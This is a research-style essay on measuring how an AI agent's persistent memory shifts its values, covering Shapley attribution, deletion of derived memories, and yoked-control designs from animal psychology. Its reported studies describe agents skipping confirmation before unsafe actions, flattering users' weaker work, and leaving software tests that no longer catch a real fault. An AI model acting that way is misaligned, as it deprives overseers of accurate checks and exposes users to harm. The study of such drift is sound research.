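A room with two lamps stays lit when either is switched off. Memories can be redundant in the same way. Suppose category A contains the user's instructions about confirmation, and category B contains the agent's records of jobs it did without asking. The score is now the share of tasks in which the agent goes ahead without asking, so drift is positive. Let v(C) be the drift score when the store contains the categories in the set C, plus all the entries outside A and B:

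- v({A, B}) = 0.40
- v({A}) = 0.38
- v({B}) = 0.38
- v(∅) = 0.05

Removing category A reduces the drift by 0.02, from 0.40 to 0.38, and so does removing category B. An experimenter who removed one category at a time might conclude that neither matters, but removing both reduces the drift by 0.35. With ten runs of forty tasks, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the experiment also couldn't distinguish 0.02 from zero.

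Adding the categories one at a time has the opposite fault. Each category alone raises the drift from 0.05 to 0.38, so each is credited with 0.33. The two credits add up to 0.66, nearly double the categories' joint effect.

The Shapley value takes an average. Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the participants who produced it, and Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019) brought it to machine learning. For a set N of n categories, category i receives

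φ_i = Σ over C ⊆ N∖{i} of [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The second bracket is the change in drift when category i joins the categories in C. The first is the probability that exactly the categories in C come before i in a random order. φ_i is therefore the average effect of adding category i, taken over every order in which the experimenter could build up the store. With two categories there are two orders, so

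φ_A = ½ × (0.38 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.40 − 0.38) = 0.165 + 0.01 = 0.175

B also receives 0.175, and the two credits add up to 0.35, the whole effect of A and B together. *MemLens* (2026) applies the Shapley value to units of an agent's memory and lists other advantages of the method. For example, an entry that never changes the outcome gets no credit, and interchangeable entries get equal credit.

Each new category doubles the number of memory stores to test, because the formula uses the drift score for all 2^n combinations of n categories. Two categories require four stores, ten require 1,024 and twenty require more than a million. At ten runs of forty tasks per store, ten categories would take 409,600 task runs.

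Sampling reduces the number of agent runs needed to estimate how much each memory contributes. *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) draws random subsets of an agent's stored rules for each problem, runs the agent once with each subset, and estimates each rule's credit from the results. These estimates are noisier than a calculation over every subset, so measuring small credits takes many samples.

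*MemTrial* (2026), which studies agents that manage investment portfolios, uses a fractional factorial design. It has four factors that can each be on or off, and it runs eight of the sixteen combinations to estimate each factor's Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every combination equal weight. Running only half the combinations mixes each factor's effect with an interaction among three factors, so the estimate is accurate only if that interaction is negligible.

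Even an exact Shapley value leaves out how the categories work together. All three of these invented stores give A and B a credit of 0.175 each:

| How A and B work | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Each adds half | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.40 |
| Both are needed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

To repair the agent, a developer would have to delete both categories in the top row, but could delete either one in the bottom row. The interaction v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅) distinguishes these cases, since it is −0.31 in the top row, zero in the middle row and +0.35 in the bottom row. When there are only a few categories, reporting the result for every combination is better than reporting the Shapley values alone.

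The credits also depend on how the experimenter draws the categories, even when the memory store stays the same. If A is split into two halves, and either half alone has the full effect of A, B's credit falls from 0.175 to about 0.12, and the two halves of A together receive about 0.23.

The Shapley value also doesn't show where the drift came from. If the user's instructions in A led the agent to start skipping confirmation, the agent would never have written the records in B without them. The formula still splits the credit evenly between A and B, because it compares finished memory stores and doesn't account for how their entries arose.

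### Copies that survive a deletion

The model itself writes most entries in a typical memory store. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system turned 2,795 turns of conversation into 967 derived memories. A stored fact may paraphrase a message, and a summary may take a detail from an older summary. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a user's profile can therefore stay active after someone deletes the conversation that supported it.

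*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) defines D as the stored entries derived from an original entry, possibly over several generations, and R as the entries the experimenter deletes. The derived entries that remain are D∖R, so deleting only the original leaves all of D in memory.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested whether an agent could still reveal information after it was deleted from memory. They planted random codes in users' messages, deleted them and then questioned the agent. When the store contained only raw messages, deleting the code from them made it unrecoverable. When the agent had also summarised its sessions into key facts, deleting the code from only the raw records left it recoverable in 21% of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 21% and 20% when nothing was deleted. Rewriting the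 summaries from cleaned text, deleting the code from them or redacting it each reduced the rate to zero.

A random code is much easier to trace than an influence on values, because the agent either repeats the code or doesn't. A note such as "works fast, dislikes fuss" can preserve the effect of the session 4 remark without sharing a word with it. The zero reported in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* shows that an exact string is gone, but a similar clean-up might not remove a change in behaviour.

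An experimenter has three main options, and in the coding agent they could give quite different results:

- **Deleting the entry.** In the earlier example, the dozen notes that restate the preference survive, and the rate of asking for confirmation rises only from 55% to 58%.
- **Deleting everything derived from it.** The restatements go too, and the rate rises to perhaps 80%. The store still contains records of smooth sessions in which the agent didn't ask. They say nothing about the preference, but the agent might never have written them without it.
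- **Rerunning without the event.** Without the user's remark, the rate in the earlier example rises to 88%.

Deleting derived entries requires a rule about what counts as derived. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) tracks dependencies between contexts to remove rephrased information along with its source. But the coding agent loads all its notes in every session, so it wrote all 26 later notes with the session 4 note in view. A rule that counted them all as derived would leave notes from only three sessions, making the agent almost the same as one starting without notes.

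Entries with several sources cause another problem. *Stashbird* (2026) keeps a stored relation if any other episode still supports it. This protects unrelated information, but it could also keep the confirmation preference because of session 9, when the agent was acting on the session 4 note. In one of its conditions, *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) instead withdraws every summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilds those with mixed sources from the remaining records.

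Both methods need a record of which entries came from which. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that systems destroy this record when they compress their memories into lossy summaries. The experimenter then has to search for derived entries by meaning and will miss some.

Rerunning avoids the search, but what it measures depends on the method. An event replay without the remark still includes the agent deleting files without asking in session 9, though nothing in the history now explains why. It measures how the remark affected the agent's record of a fixed history. In a live rerun, the agent might ask before deleting the files, so the comparison measures the remark's total effect, including its effect on what the agent did next.

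*AfterDeleteBench* compares a history in which the agent never received a piece of information with one in which the agent received it and the experimenter later deleted it. The same comparison would suit a study of values, where any difference in drift between the two histories would measure the effects that remained after deletion.

### Biased and neutral memories in tool use

Dabas and colleagues in effect ran an ablation with neutral filler. They wrote 105 scenarios about professional tasks, each with two sets of five or six memories about the user's private life. One set showed a trait, such as impatience, frugality or a relaxed attitude to risk. The other was mundane but matched the first in structure, format, length and level of detail. In one scenario, a user who skims novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent has to choose between quick, standard and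 comprehensive validation.

The researchers ran each scenario five times with no memories, five times with neutral ones and five times with biased ones. They then calculated the share of important settings that moved to a worse value than in the matching run without memories. If an agent in the catalogue task switched to quick validation and a weaker check for duplicates but still made a backup, its degradation rate was 2/3. The measure of drift was

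Δ = r_b − r_n

where r_b is the degradation rate with biased memories and r_n the rate with neutral ones.

Subtracting the neutral rate matters because the scoring counts only changes for the worse. Random variation between two runs can therefore raise a degradation rate but never lower it. The neutral rate includes both this noise and any effect of having memories in the prompt, so subtracting it removes most of both.

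| Model | Neutral memories | Biased memories | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 83.0% | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.5% | 79.7% | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.9% | 72.3% | 64.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.0% | 70.0% | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.1% | 66.0% | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 50.0% | 43.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 40.7% | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.2% | 38.3% | 33.1 |

The effect persisted when a memory system, rather than the researchers, controlled what was stored and retrieved. Across three such systems, the difference was 26 to 36 points for GPT-5.4 and 59 to 68 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

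Another experiment gives a real example of redundancy. In the 21 scenarios about impatience, the researchers kept the number of memories fixed and varied how many were biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a degradation rate of 7% when none were biased, 88% when a quarter were, and 89% when all were. Replacing three-quarters of the biased entries with neutral ones therefore made almost no difference. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would probably have concluded that each had almost no effect. GPT-5.4 responded more gradually and reached 31% with only biased memories. Its rate for the same trait was 48.4% in the main results, so its curve deserves less weight.

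Part of the effect came from shared wording. For example, a memory about preferring a "quick" look shares a word with the tool's "quick" setting. To remove this overlap, the researchers gave each scenario the biased memories from another scenario about the same trait, after checking that these memories shared no terms with the request or the tool's options. The difference fell from 74.2 to 63.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43.0 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4. Rewording the entries can separate the effect of the trait from that of the matching words, but deleting a whole category can't, because it removes both.

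These are worst-case figures because a language model revised the scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective versions. The results show that memory content can change settings it should not affect, but not that any agent came to value speed or thrift for its own sake.

### Notes added to an empty store

Liang and colleagues, in *The Memory Trap*, added a single kind of memory to an otherwise empty store. Their tests relate more directly to values because they cover unsafe actions, honest feedback and the hiding of software faults. An agent first completed harmless sessions with a user whose messages the researchers had scripted, then wrote a note about those sessions. A fresh session automatically loaded either the note or the raw transcript, without retrieval. The researchers tested five Claude models and,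 in less detail, GPT-5.6.

The researchers created *permission notes* during minor clean-up jobs, when the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. For *priority notes*, the user instead said "you should prioritize speed here". The researchers then tested the agents in simulated situations with much higher stakes, such as approving a payment run to an unverified account. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time.

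Permission notes raised the rate to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the set of tasks. Priority notes raised it to 51–72% and 13–28%, respectively. Priority notes had the smaller effect in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was coding tasks in which Sonnet 4.6 could have run an extra check itself. GPT-5.6 started from a higher baseline. On tasks that called for confirmation, priority notes raised its rate from 18% to 30% in everyday scenarios and from 15% to 31% in coding scenarios.

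This kind of drift evidently doesn't require explicit permission. Some tasks had no user to ask, only an optional check that would have revealed the problem. Agents with permission notes often skipped that check too, so they weren't only respecting a user's wish to be left alone. Even so, an agent may have wrongly inferred that its user would always choose speed over care, while caring about safety as much as before.

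In a second experiment, users who had suffered a setback asked for either kindness or strict criticism. The agents wrote *empathy notes* or *rigor notes* and later judged unrelated work. With empathy notes, every Claude model chose the user's weaker poem over a better one more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 21% to 55% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 52.5% to 84.0%. GPT-5.6 also rose, from 65% to 93%. The effects on mathematics were smaller. The share of incorrect solutions in which Sonnet 4.6 missed errors rose from 22.0% to 29.3%, and the share for Opus 4.7 rose from 15.6% to 21.8%.

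Rigor notes had the opposite effect. Without memory, the Claude models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With rigor notes, the rate was 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. Rigor notes also reduced how often Opus 4.7 chose the user's poem when it was the better one, from 55% of pairs to 24%.

The two kinds of note pushed judgements in opposite directions, so the presence of extra text alone can't explain the results. A store with both kinds might also show little average drift because two strong influences offset each other. Deleting either category would then reveal the other's effect.

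The third comparison was between notes and transcripts of the same sessions. For permission notes, the table below gives the rate of unsafe actions on tasks that called for confirmation, averaged over everyday and coding scenarios. It also gives results from an experiment on honesty in coding, in which the agent had correctly updated outdated software tests in ten earlier sessions and then met a correct test that had caught a real fault. "Masked" is the share of cases in which the agent left a test that no longer detected the fault.

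| Model | Unsafe: no memory | Unsafe: transcript | Unsafe: note | Masked: no memory | Masked: transcript | Masked: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

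Between 69% and 94% of the Claude models' permission notes turned a single remark into a standing rule, whereas a transcript preserves the setting in which the user gave the instruction. This helps explain why notes usually had a larger effect than transcripts. But on tasks where the agent applied a batch of reviewed decisions, Sonnet 4.6 reached about 83% with either.

The comparison also suggests that a deletion could fail badly if it missed the derived copies. For Sonnet 5, the transcript caused no masking beyond the baseline, while the note caused a great deal. If its store had contained both, deleting only the transcript would probably have changed almost nothing.

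The masking rates are less precise than 600 trials each would suggest, because those trials used only six sets of notes per model. Opus 4.8 masked 8.0% of faults after five sessions, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen, which looks more like variation between notes than a trend. Fable 5's safety filter ended 90.7% of its transcript trials early, and the researchers counted those trials as cases without masking.

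Adding notes to an empty store shows that one kind of note can be enough to change behaviour, but not how much an agent with thirty varied notes depends on that kind, because other notes may repeat or counteract it. The researchers also didn't combine permission and priority notes, so it isn't clear whether the two are redundant or reinforce each other.

In the test that came closest to a fuller memory store, the memory file already contained a profile of the user's unrelated interests, such as gardening. A profile of about 1,200 characters changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. When the researchers lengthened it to about 2,300 characters, Sonnet 4.6's average rate fell from 80.1% to 52.8%. The main reason seems to be that the model wrote fewer standing rules. The rules it did write were about as harmful as before, at 77.7% in everyday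 tasks and 82.4% in coding, so the irrelevant text changed what the agent recorded more than how it used the record.

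## Yoked controls in animal and human experiments

Shuffling and ablation can't test the last explanation of the coding agent's drift, that its own choices produced the experiences that changed it. To find out whether making those choices mattered, a researcher needs a second agent that has the same history but didn't make the choices that produced it. Psychologists have used this comparison, called a yoked control, with animals and people since the 1950s.

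### One subject acts and both receive the result

In the classic design, the experimenter randomly assigns one of two subjects to be the controller and the other to be the yoked partner. Each time the controller's behaviour produces an event, such as a food pellet or the end of an electric shock, the partner receives the same event at the same moment, whatever the partner is doing. Both subjects later take the same test.

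Suppose a rat earns 40 pellets in an hour by pressing a lever and is then livelier than a rat that got none. The food alone might explain the difference. A yoked partner gets 40 pellets at the same times without earning them, so if the first rat is livelier than this partner too, earning the food seems to be the reason.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, give control an exact definition. A subject controls an outcome if, for at least one act,

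P(outcome | act) ≠ P(outcome | no act)

If a dog can end a shock by pressing a panel, the chance that the shock stops within a second might be 95% when it presses and 5% when it doesn't. For its yoked partner, the chance might be 20% either way. The shock will still sometimes stop just after the partner presses the panel, and a partner that noticed only those coincidences could conclude that pressing works. To learn that it has no control, it also has to notice how often the shock stops when it doesn't press.

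### Paired kittens

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein joined kittens in ten pairs with a physical bar and placed them in a striped cylinder for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. The bar carried the other around in a small box, so that it saw much the same moving stripes without walking. Eight of the pairs had lived in darkness until then. The other two had seen some light, but only while the researchers held them still.

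After an average of about thirty hours in the cylinder, the active kittens from the dark-reared pairs put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, but their passive partners did not. The researchers also tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one side and far below the other. The active kittens always stepped down onto the shallow side, while the passive ones chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. The passive kittens behaved normally after two days of freedom in a lighted room, so the experiment had not damaged their eyes.

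Held and Hein concluded that kittens learn to guide their movements by sight only when their own movements change what they see. The yoke equalised what the kittens saw, but the passive kittens had no practice at walking in the light, and they may have paid less attention to stripes that moved regardless of what they did.

### Seligman and Maier's dogs

The best-known yoked experiment followed from an unexplained finding in Overmier and Seligman (1967), *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*. Dogs that had received inescapable shocks in a harness often failed to escape shock later in a different apparatus, where they only had to jump over a barrier. A stronger shock in the second apparatus made no difference, so the dogs had probably not just grown used to it. Dogs paralysed by the drug curare during the first shocks also failed to escape, which makes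 it unlikely that the failures came from a learned movement that interfered with jumping.

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether dogs fail to escape shock because they previously had no control over it. They split 24 dogs into three groups of eight. The Escape group received 64 shocks in a harness, and a dog could end each one by pressing a panel with its head. The "Yoked" group also received 64 shocks, but pressing the panel had no effect. The Normal group received none. All the dogs then had ten trials in a shuttle box, which has two compartments with a barrier between them. The shocked dogs had these trials a day after their harness session. In each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a shock that lasted until the dog jumped the barrier, up to a maximum of 50 seconds.

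| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures in ten trials | Dogs that failed nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Normal | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| "Yoked" | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

Later, the dogs that had been able to end the shocks behaved like dogs that had never been shocked. Seligman and Maier retested the six worst-performing yoked dogs after a week, and five failed every trial.

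According to the method section from 1967, the yoked dogs were matched to the Escape group's average rather than to individual partners. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the Escape group's average for that trial, for a total of 226 seconds over the session. A yoked dog could therefore have received much more or less shock than any particular dog in the Escape group, although the groups matched on average. Most accounts suggest tighter yoking. Baratta and colleagues, two of whom ran the original experiment, write that each yoked dog's shock ended when its partner in the Escape group pressed the panel.

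Seligman and Maier also dropped two dogs from the Escape group because the dogs failed to learn to press the panel. Any equally slow dogs in the yoked group stayed in, since they had nothing to learn. If both dropped dogs had failed in the shuttle box, the failures would have been 2 of 10 Escape dogs against 6 of 8 yoked dogs, and the p-value on Fisher's exact test would have risen from 0.007 to about 0.05. One of the dropped dogs was too ill to test. Seligman and Maier tested the other after 48 hours and it escaped normally, but Overmier and Seligman had found that the failure to escape doesn't appear after a gap that long.

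A second experiment strengthens the result. Nine dogs first had ten trials in the shuttle box with shocks they could escape, then received 64 inescapable five-second shocks in the harness the next day. Back in the shuttle box on the third day, they escaped about as well as nine dogs that had received no shocks in the harness. Nine dogs that received the harness shocks without the early training did significantly worse. Seligman and Maier then added nine more dogs, whose first shocks in the shuttle box lasted as long on average as those of the trained dogs but didn't stop when they jumped. These dogs did as badly as the untrained ones, so early shocks protected a dog only if it had been able to end them.

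### A theory that its authors reversed

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would stop the shock, and so had little reason to try. This became the theory of learned helplessness. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman wrote that the theory "got it backwards". On their later account, passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged shock, but an animal can learn that it has control, which prevents the passivity.

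The 1967 results fit both accounts. Passivity here is measured relative to the Normal group, which scores 0. On the original account, lack of control adds an amount u, so the Escape group scores 0 and the yoked group scores u. On the later account, shock adds h to both shocked groups and control removes c, so the Escape group scores h − c and the yoked group scores h. If c is about as large as h, the two accounts predict the same three results. A yoked comparison can measure how much difference control makes, but it can't show whether that difference comes from having control or lacking it.

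The evidence for the reversal comes from brain studies, mostly in male rats. Baratta and colleagues describe experiments in which one rat could end a shock to its tail by turning a wheel and its partner could not. The inescapable shocks strongly activated cells that release serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. Blocking this activity during the shocks prevented the later changes in behaviour, and activating the cells with a drug produced the same changes without any shock. In the rats with control, part of the prefrontal cortex detected that turning the wheel worked and reduced the serotonin cells' response. The cells also stay oversensitive for about as long as the changes in behaviour last. This helps explain why helplessness usually wears off within two or three days, which would be odd if it were a learned belief.

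Control over shock changes only some of an animal's responses to it. Baratta and colleagues report that rats with and without control had similar stress-hormone responses, and both groups lost some of their preference for sugar water. A researcher who measured only those outcomes would have concluded that control makes no difference.

### Executive monkeys and Weiss's rats

A yoked experiment can give the wrong answer if the experimenter uses the subjects' behavior to choose which ones get control. Brady, Porter and colleagues (1958), in *Avoidance Behavior and the Development of Duodenal Ulcers*, kept four pairs of monkeys in restraining chairs. A shock came every 20 seconds unless one monkey, the "executive", pressed a lever, which postponed the shock for both. Six-hour sessions alternated with six hours of rest. The executives developed severe ulcers, but their partners did not. The first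 executive died after 23 days. *Ulcers in "Executive" Monkeys* (Brady, 1958) brought the work to a wide audience, and many readers took it as proof that responsibility makes people ill.

But the researchers had first tested the monkeys on the lever and made the ones that pressed fastest the executives, so the two groups differed in temperament as well as control. If monkeys that respond quickly to a threat are more prone to ulcers, the executives would still have been the ones to fall ill even if control had no effect. Random assignment would have removed this problem, but four pairs would still have been a very small sample. If exactly one monkey in each pair was going to fall ill regardless of control, random assignment would have made it the executive in all four pairs one time in sixteen.

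Jay Weiss assigned rats to their roles at random and found the opposite. Weiss (1972), in *Psychological Factors in Stress and Disease*, describes experiments with groups of three rats. One rat could turn a wheel to stop or prevent shocks to its tail, a yoked rat received the same shocks but could not control them, and the third received no shocks. The yoked rats developed more ulcers than the rats with control. According to *Health consequences of a loss of control*, a textbook figure based on his work, the rat with control was no more likely to develop ulcers than the unshocked one.

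Weiss also found that ulcers became more common as rats responded more often, and less common when a response brought a clear sign that it had worked. This may explain the executive monkeys' ulcers, since they responded quickly and a successful response only meant that no shock came. The rats with control also had worse ulcers than their yoked partners when turning the wheel itself brought a brief shock.

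### Church's objection

Random assignment would have prevented the error with the monkeys, but it does not make a yoked comparison fair, as Russell Church argued in *Systematic Effect of Random Error in the Yoked Control Design* (1964). It makes controllers and partners alike on average, but the events both receive depend on the controller's characteristics and not the partner's. This alone can make the two groups' results differ.

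The following example is constructed. Half the subjects are sensitive and make one response each time an event occurs. The other half are insensitive and make none. Having control has no effect on anyone's responses. As controllers, sensitive subjects produce 10 events, and insensitive ones produce 2 through chance movements that don't count as responses. If the experimenter pairs subjects at random, these four kinds of pair are equally common:

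| Controller | Partner | Events for each | Controller's responses | Partner's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | Sensitive | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitive | Insensitive | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Insensitive | Sensitive | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Insensitive | Insensitive | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The controllers average 5 responses and their partners 3, even though control had no effect. A researcher would naturally credit the difference to control, because both groups contain the same mix of subjects and received the same total number of events. The difference actually comes from how the events were distributed. Among the controllers, the sensitive subjects always received the higher number of events, while among the partners they did so only half the time.

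The size of the error has a simple formula. Let s be a subject's responses per event and n the number of events it produces when it has control. Controllers average E[s × n] responses. A partner's sensitivity has nothing to do with the number of events it receives, so partners average E[s] × E[n]. The gap is

E[s × n] − E[s] × E[n] = Cov(s, n)

which is the covariance of sensitivity and number of events. Here it is 5 − (0.5 × 6) = 2.

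Adding subjects doesn't reduce the bias. With a thousand pairs the expected gap is still 2, and the researcher would be more confident in the wrong conclusion. The bias is limited if the controllers all produce similar numbers of events, because a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. In the example these are 0.5 for sensitivity and 4 for events, and their product is 2, so the bias is as large as it can be. If the number of events varied a tenth as much, the bias could be no larger than 0.2. Reports of yoked experiments should therefore give the variation in the controllers' events as well as the average. The limit on the bias applies only if responses rise in proportion to events.

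The same objection applies to the dogs, even though they had no individual partners. Suppose, again hypothetically, that half of all dogs suffer one unit of harm for every second of shock, while the rest suffer none. If the vulnerable dogs struggle harder and find the panel sooner, they might receive 126 seconds of shock in the Escape group while the others receive 326. That group would average 226 seconds of shock and 63 units of harm. In the yoked group every dog receives 226 seconds, so the average harm is 113 units, even though having control did not protect any dog in the Escape group.

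Bias of this kind would have to be extreme to explain the results, in which the Escape group showed no sign of harm and six of the eight yoked dogs almost never escaped. The objection also applies less to the second experiment. Trained and untrained dogs received shocks of the same fixed length in the harness, so a dog's characteristics did not affect how much shock it received there.

### Attempts to repair the design

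Church's bias seems to have produced at least one well-known finding. Cormier (1974), in *Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons*, re-examined experiments in which people learned to blink at a signal before a puff of air reached the eye. Controllers who blinked in time avoided the puff, and their partners received a puff whenever the controllers did. In an experiment that Moore and Gormezano published in 1961, the controllers blinked more reliably than their partners, apparently because blinking let them avoid the puff.

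The alternative explanation is that controllers receive about as many puffs as they need. A slow learner keeps missing the signal and so keeps getting puffs until it starts to blink in time. A slow learner yoked to a fast one stops getting puffs too early. A fast learner yoked to a slow one gets plenty of extra puffs but has little left to learn, so its gain doesn't make up for the slow learner's loss.

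Cormier tested this with 228 rabbits and several changes to the yoking. The constructed example shows what such changes could be expected to achieve:

| Change to the design | Gap in the example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Several partners for each controller | 2 | The average is more precise but just as biased |
| Partners swap roles | 2 | Each subject's two results can differ because of its partner |
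| Partners matched for sensitivity | 0 | The match has to be nearly perfect |
| Each subject later receives its own events again | 0 | The subject has changed since the first time |

Cormier concluded that bias caused the difference in learning between the controller rabbits and their yoked partners, and that it might also explain such differences in other studies with yoked groups.

Even perfectly matched subjects can bias a yoked comparison, because a subject's sensitivity varies from moment to moment. A rat that presses a lever for food is awake and near the lever when the food arrives. Its yoked partner, even an identical twin, may be asleep. The rat in control therefore tends to be readier for each event than its partner. Copies of an AI agent would start out perfectly matched, which removes one source of this bias but not necessarily all of them.

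Some psychologists continued to defend the design, but when Church reviewed the debate in 1989, he was, if anything, more critical than before. He concluded that the flaws were serious, that no modification could correct them, and that researchers should not use yoked controls to infer the effect of the link between a response and its consequence.

Many researchers still use yoked controls. The constructed example shows that identical shocks aren't enough to rule out other causes, but Baratta and colleagues still maintain that they are, and that any difference between a rat with control and its yoked partner must therefore come from control. Their experiments are better protected than that argument suggests. The rats learn to turn the wheel within minutes, which probably leaves little variation in how much shock the controllers receive, and direct interventions on the brain support the same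 conclusion without relying on yoking alone. Church's verdict seems right for a modest difference between yoked groups with no other supporting evidence, but too strict for a very large difference or one that other methods confirm.

### Learning from examples that someone else chose

In studies of human learning, the events are pieces of information. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, asked people to work out how a set of objects divided into categories. Selection learners chose which objects to see. Reception learners saw examples without choosing them. Yoked learners also had no choice, but saw exactly the sequence that a selection learner had chosen.

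These groups separate two possible benefits of choosing. If chosen examples are more informative for everybody, yoked learners should do better than reception learners. If it matters who chose the examples, selection learners should do better than yoked learners, even though both see the same objects. Selection learners did better than their yoked partners when the category rule used one feature, but not when it combined two. MacDonald and Frank (2016) later replicated the general advantage of active over passive learning.

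Markant and Gureckis attribute the advantage to what they call a hypothesis-dependent sampling bias. People choose examples to test their current hypothesis, and those examples may be of little use to someone with a different one. For example, Ana and Ben might be learning to classify objects that vary in size and tilt, where large objects belong to one category. Ana suspects that size matters and has narrowed the boundary to between 8 and 12 centimetres, so she asks about a 10-centimetre object, and the answer halves that range. Ben, who is yoked to Ana, thinks tilt matters, but she has kept tilt constant throughout, so her examples never test his hypothesis.

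If Ben could consider every possible rule at once, he would learn as much from the object as Ana does. He is at a disadvantage because people tend to consider only a few ideas at a time. This is also a version of the mismatch that Church described, since Ben's examples, unlike Ana's, depend on someone else. The mismatch is a bias in experiments meant to isolate the effect of being in control, but it may also be most of the reason people learn well from their own choices.

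Markant and Gureckis suggested a different explanation in an earlier paper, *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*. There too, people learned categories faster when they chose the examples themselves, and the examples alone didn't account for the advantage. Markant and Gureckis suggested that choosing makes people more engaged, so that they keep more hypotheses in mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Active Learning* lists several more possibilities, including better coordinated attention and closer monitoring of what one already knows.

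A researcher could test whether fit or engagement explains the selector's advantage by asking yoked learners for their current hypothesis before each example. A yoked learner who happens to share the selector's hypothesis should learn about as much as the selector if the explanation is fit, but less if it is engagement.

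## What a yoked AI agent can and cannot show

In a yoked experiment with AI agents, the *donor* is the agent whose choices produced a history, and the *recipient* is the agent that receives it. The simplest version is a *memory transplant*, in which the experimenter copies the donor's finished memory store into the recipient and gives both agents the same value tests. Suppose the coding agent is the donor and asks for confirmation in 55% of tasks, and a fresh copy loaded with the donor's thirty notes also asks in 55%. The recipient drifted just as far without making any of the choices behind the notes. The scores would have matched even if those choices had mattered a great deal, so the match doesn't show that making them had no effect.

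### The exact-copy argument

An *exact copy* of an agent has the same weights, prompt and settings as the original. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent's weights are fixed, the probability of each thing it might do in a test depends only on its weights, its prompt, the memory it loads, the test environment and the sampling settings.
2. An exact copy has the donor's weights, prompt and sampling settings.
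3. After the transplant, the copy loads the same memory as the donor and takes the test in the same environment.
4. Every possible action therefore has the same probability for both agents, and their measured scores can differ only through sampling noise.

In the notation of the drift score, with D for the donor and R for the recipient,

V(θ_R, p_R, M_D) − V(θ_D, p_D, M_D) = 0 whenever θ_R = θ_D and p_R = p_D

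The formula has no term for who produced M_D. A significance test at the 5% level would therefore find a difference 5% of the time, whether the donor's choices had no effect on the donor or a huge one. Since a null result is equally likely in both cases, it is no evidence about the effect of choice.

A memory transplant copies everything the donor's choices left behind. If skipping a question in session 5 changed the coding agent, the change is in its notes, which the recipient gets. In a yoked experiment on rats, by contrast, a rat that turns a wheel to stop a shock carries the effects of doing so in its brain, and its partner doesn't get a copy of that brain.

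*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates the first premise with a game in which a language model is supposed to hold a secret choice among ten options. If no choice has entered the transcript, every run has the same transcript and so the same model state. Without a recorded choice, the model's later answers were spread across all ten options. When the context contained a line giving the secret choice as option 8, the model put about 99.9% of its answer probability on that option. When a model's own pick entered the context, its later preference followed the pick in about 99% of cases. With fixed weights, a choice affects later behaviour through the text it leaves, and a transplant copies that text.

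### Copies that aren't exact

The premises can fail without the experimenter noticing, most obviously when the agent keeps state outside its memory store. The coding agent may have saved a checklist in the project folder, changed a setting in its account or written a script that deletes files without a prompt. If the experimenter copies the notes but not the folder, the recipient will read "follow the clean-up checklist" and find no checklist. It may then ask for confirmation more often than the donor because part of the donor's history is missing. Copying the whole machine, including files and settings, avoids this.

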